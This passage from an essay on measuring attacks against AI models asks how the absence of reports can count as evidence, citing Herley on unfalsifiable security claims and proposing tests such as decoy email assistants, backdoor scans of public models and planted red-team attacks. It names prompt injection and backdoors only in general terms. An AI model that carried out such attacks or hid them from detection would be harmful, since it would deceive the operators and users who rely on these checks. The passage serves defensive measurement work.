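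NASA's caution seems right for the total number of attacks on models, but it shouldn't extend to every question, because even poor data can rule some things out. The near-absence of visible sabotage is evidence that it is rare, and the phishing study shows that crude evasion was common in at least one company's traffic. Reports can also prove that a certain kind of attack happens, even if they are a poor measure of how often.

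### What would count against hidden attacks?

A sceptic can fairly object that the idea of hidden attacks fits every possible observation, because reports would show that attacks are happening and a lack of reports would show only that they are hidden. The idea is therefore no use for working out what is going on.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows how common this problem is in computer security. Suppose someone claims that criminals will guess a six-letter password. If nobody guesses it, the claim's defender can always say that criminals just haven't done so yet. Unless the claim includes a deadline, no amount of time without an incident can refute it. Herley mentions that he had used such a password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. He adds that if no evidence can show that a security measure is unnecessary, companies will keep adding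 measures, never drop any, and be unable to tell which ones matter most.

His remedy is to state in advance what would show the claim to be wrong. The statement "there are hidden attacks on models" can't be tested this way, because one attack anywhere would make it true. A testable claim would be "more than 1% of the pages that this detector passed as harmless last month were evasions", which somebody with access to the detector could check in a few weeks.

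Dodson and colleagues show what a serious search for missing attacks looks like. They didn't treat the lack of reports about industrial controllers as proof of anything. Instead, they looked in three places where attacks or preparations for them should have left traces:

- *Decoys.* A security company ran 120 fake industrial devices in 22 countries and gave the researchers a year of its records. Of about 80,000 interactions, some 1,000 tried to change how a device behaved. All but nine of these came from variants of Mirai, which were after the decoy routers and had no interest in industrial equipment.
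- *Criminals' conversations.* The researchers searched more than 70 million posts from hacker forums. They found fewer than 30 relevant discussions, and no sign of a community that was developing tools.
- *Infected machines.* They checked the network addresses of about 150,000 devices a day that Mirai had taken over. None was looking for industrial controllers to infect.

The three sources have different gaps, so it is unlikely that all of them missed a large wave of attacks. The researchers acknowledge that decoys can't measure targeted attacks, because a spy who wants to disable a particular power station has no reason to visit a fake one.

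Nobody seems to have done anything as thorough for attacks on models, but several similar tests are possible. Each of the following results would count against the claim that a certain kind of attack is common but hidden:

1. *Reviewers find nothing in a random sample of inputs that raised no alarm.* If they checked 30,000 pages that a phishing detector had passed as harmless and found no evasions, the true share would probably be below 1 in 10,000. For a detector that sees 300,000 pages a month, that means fewer than 30 undetected evasions. If the reviewers would recognise only half of the evasions they saw, the limit doubles to 60.
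2. *Decoy assistants receive no malicious instructions.* Researchers could connect email assistants to 1,000 mailboxes full of fake invoices. If no hidden instructions arrived in a year, an office with 100 mailboxes could expect fewer than one such attack every three years. Like the fake factory equipment, the mailboxes would miss attackers who choose their victims carefully.
3. *Scans of popular models find no backdoors.* If a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors found none in 10,000 public models, probably no more than 3 or 4 of them would have one. The result would apply only to the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can recognise.
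4. *Staff catch planted attacks but no real ones.* A company could secretly carry out 100 harmless attacks on its own model. If its staff recognised 90 of them and found no genuine attack all year, there were probably no more than three or four genuine ones of the same kinds. If they recognised only 2, there could have been 150.

The fourth test is the most useful because it measures part of r directly. A company's lack of reports is real evidence that attacks are absent if the company has passed this test, but almost none if it has never tried it. The test is cheap enough for many companies to run, and a regulator could ask for the result without requesting trade secrets. It wouldn't show whether a company would make public an attack it recognised, but the company would at least know how much its own lack of reports counts as evidence.

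No comparable experiment exists for membership inference by a single query, or for backdoors that no practical test can detect. A planted query would show only that staff can't distinguish it from normal use, which is already clear. It is reasonable to warn that such attacks are possible and to make them harder, but the claim that they are already common is the kind Herley objects to.
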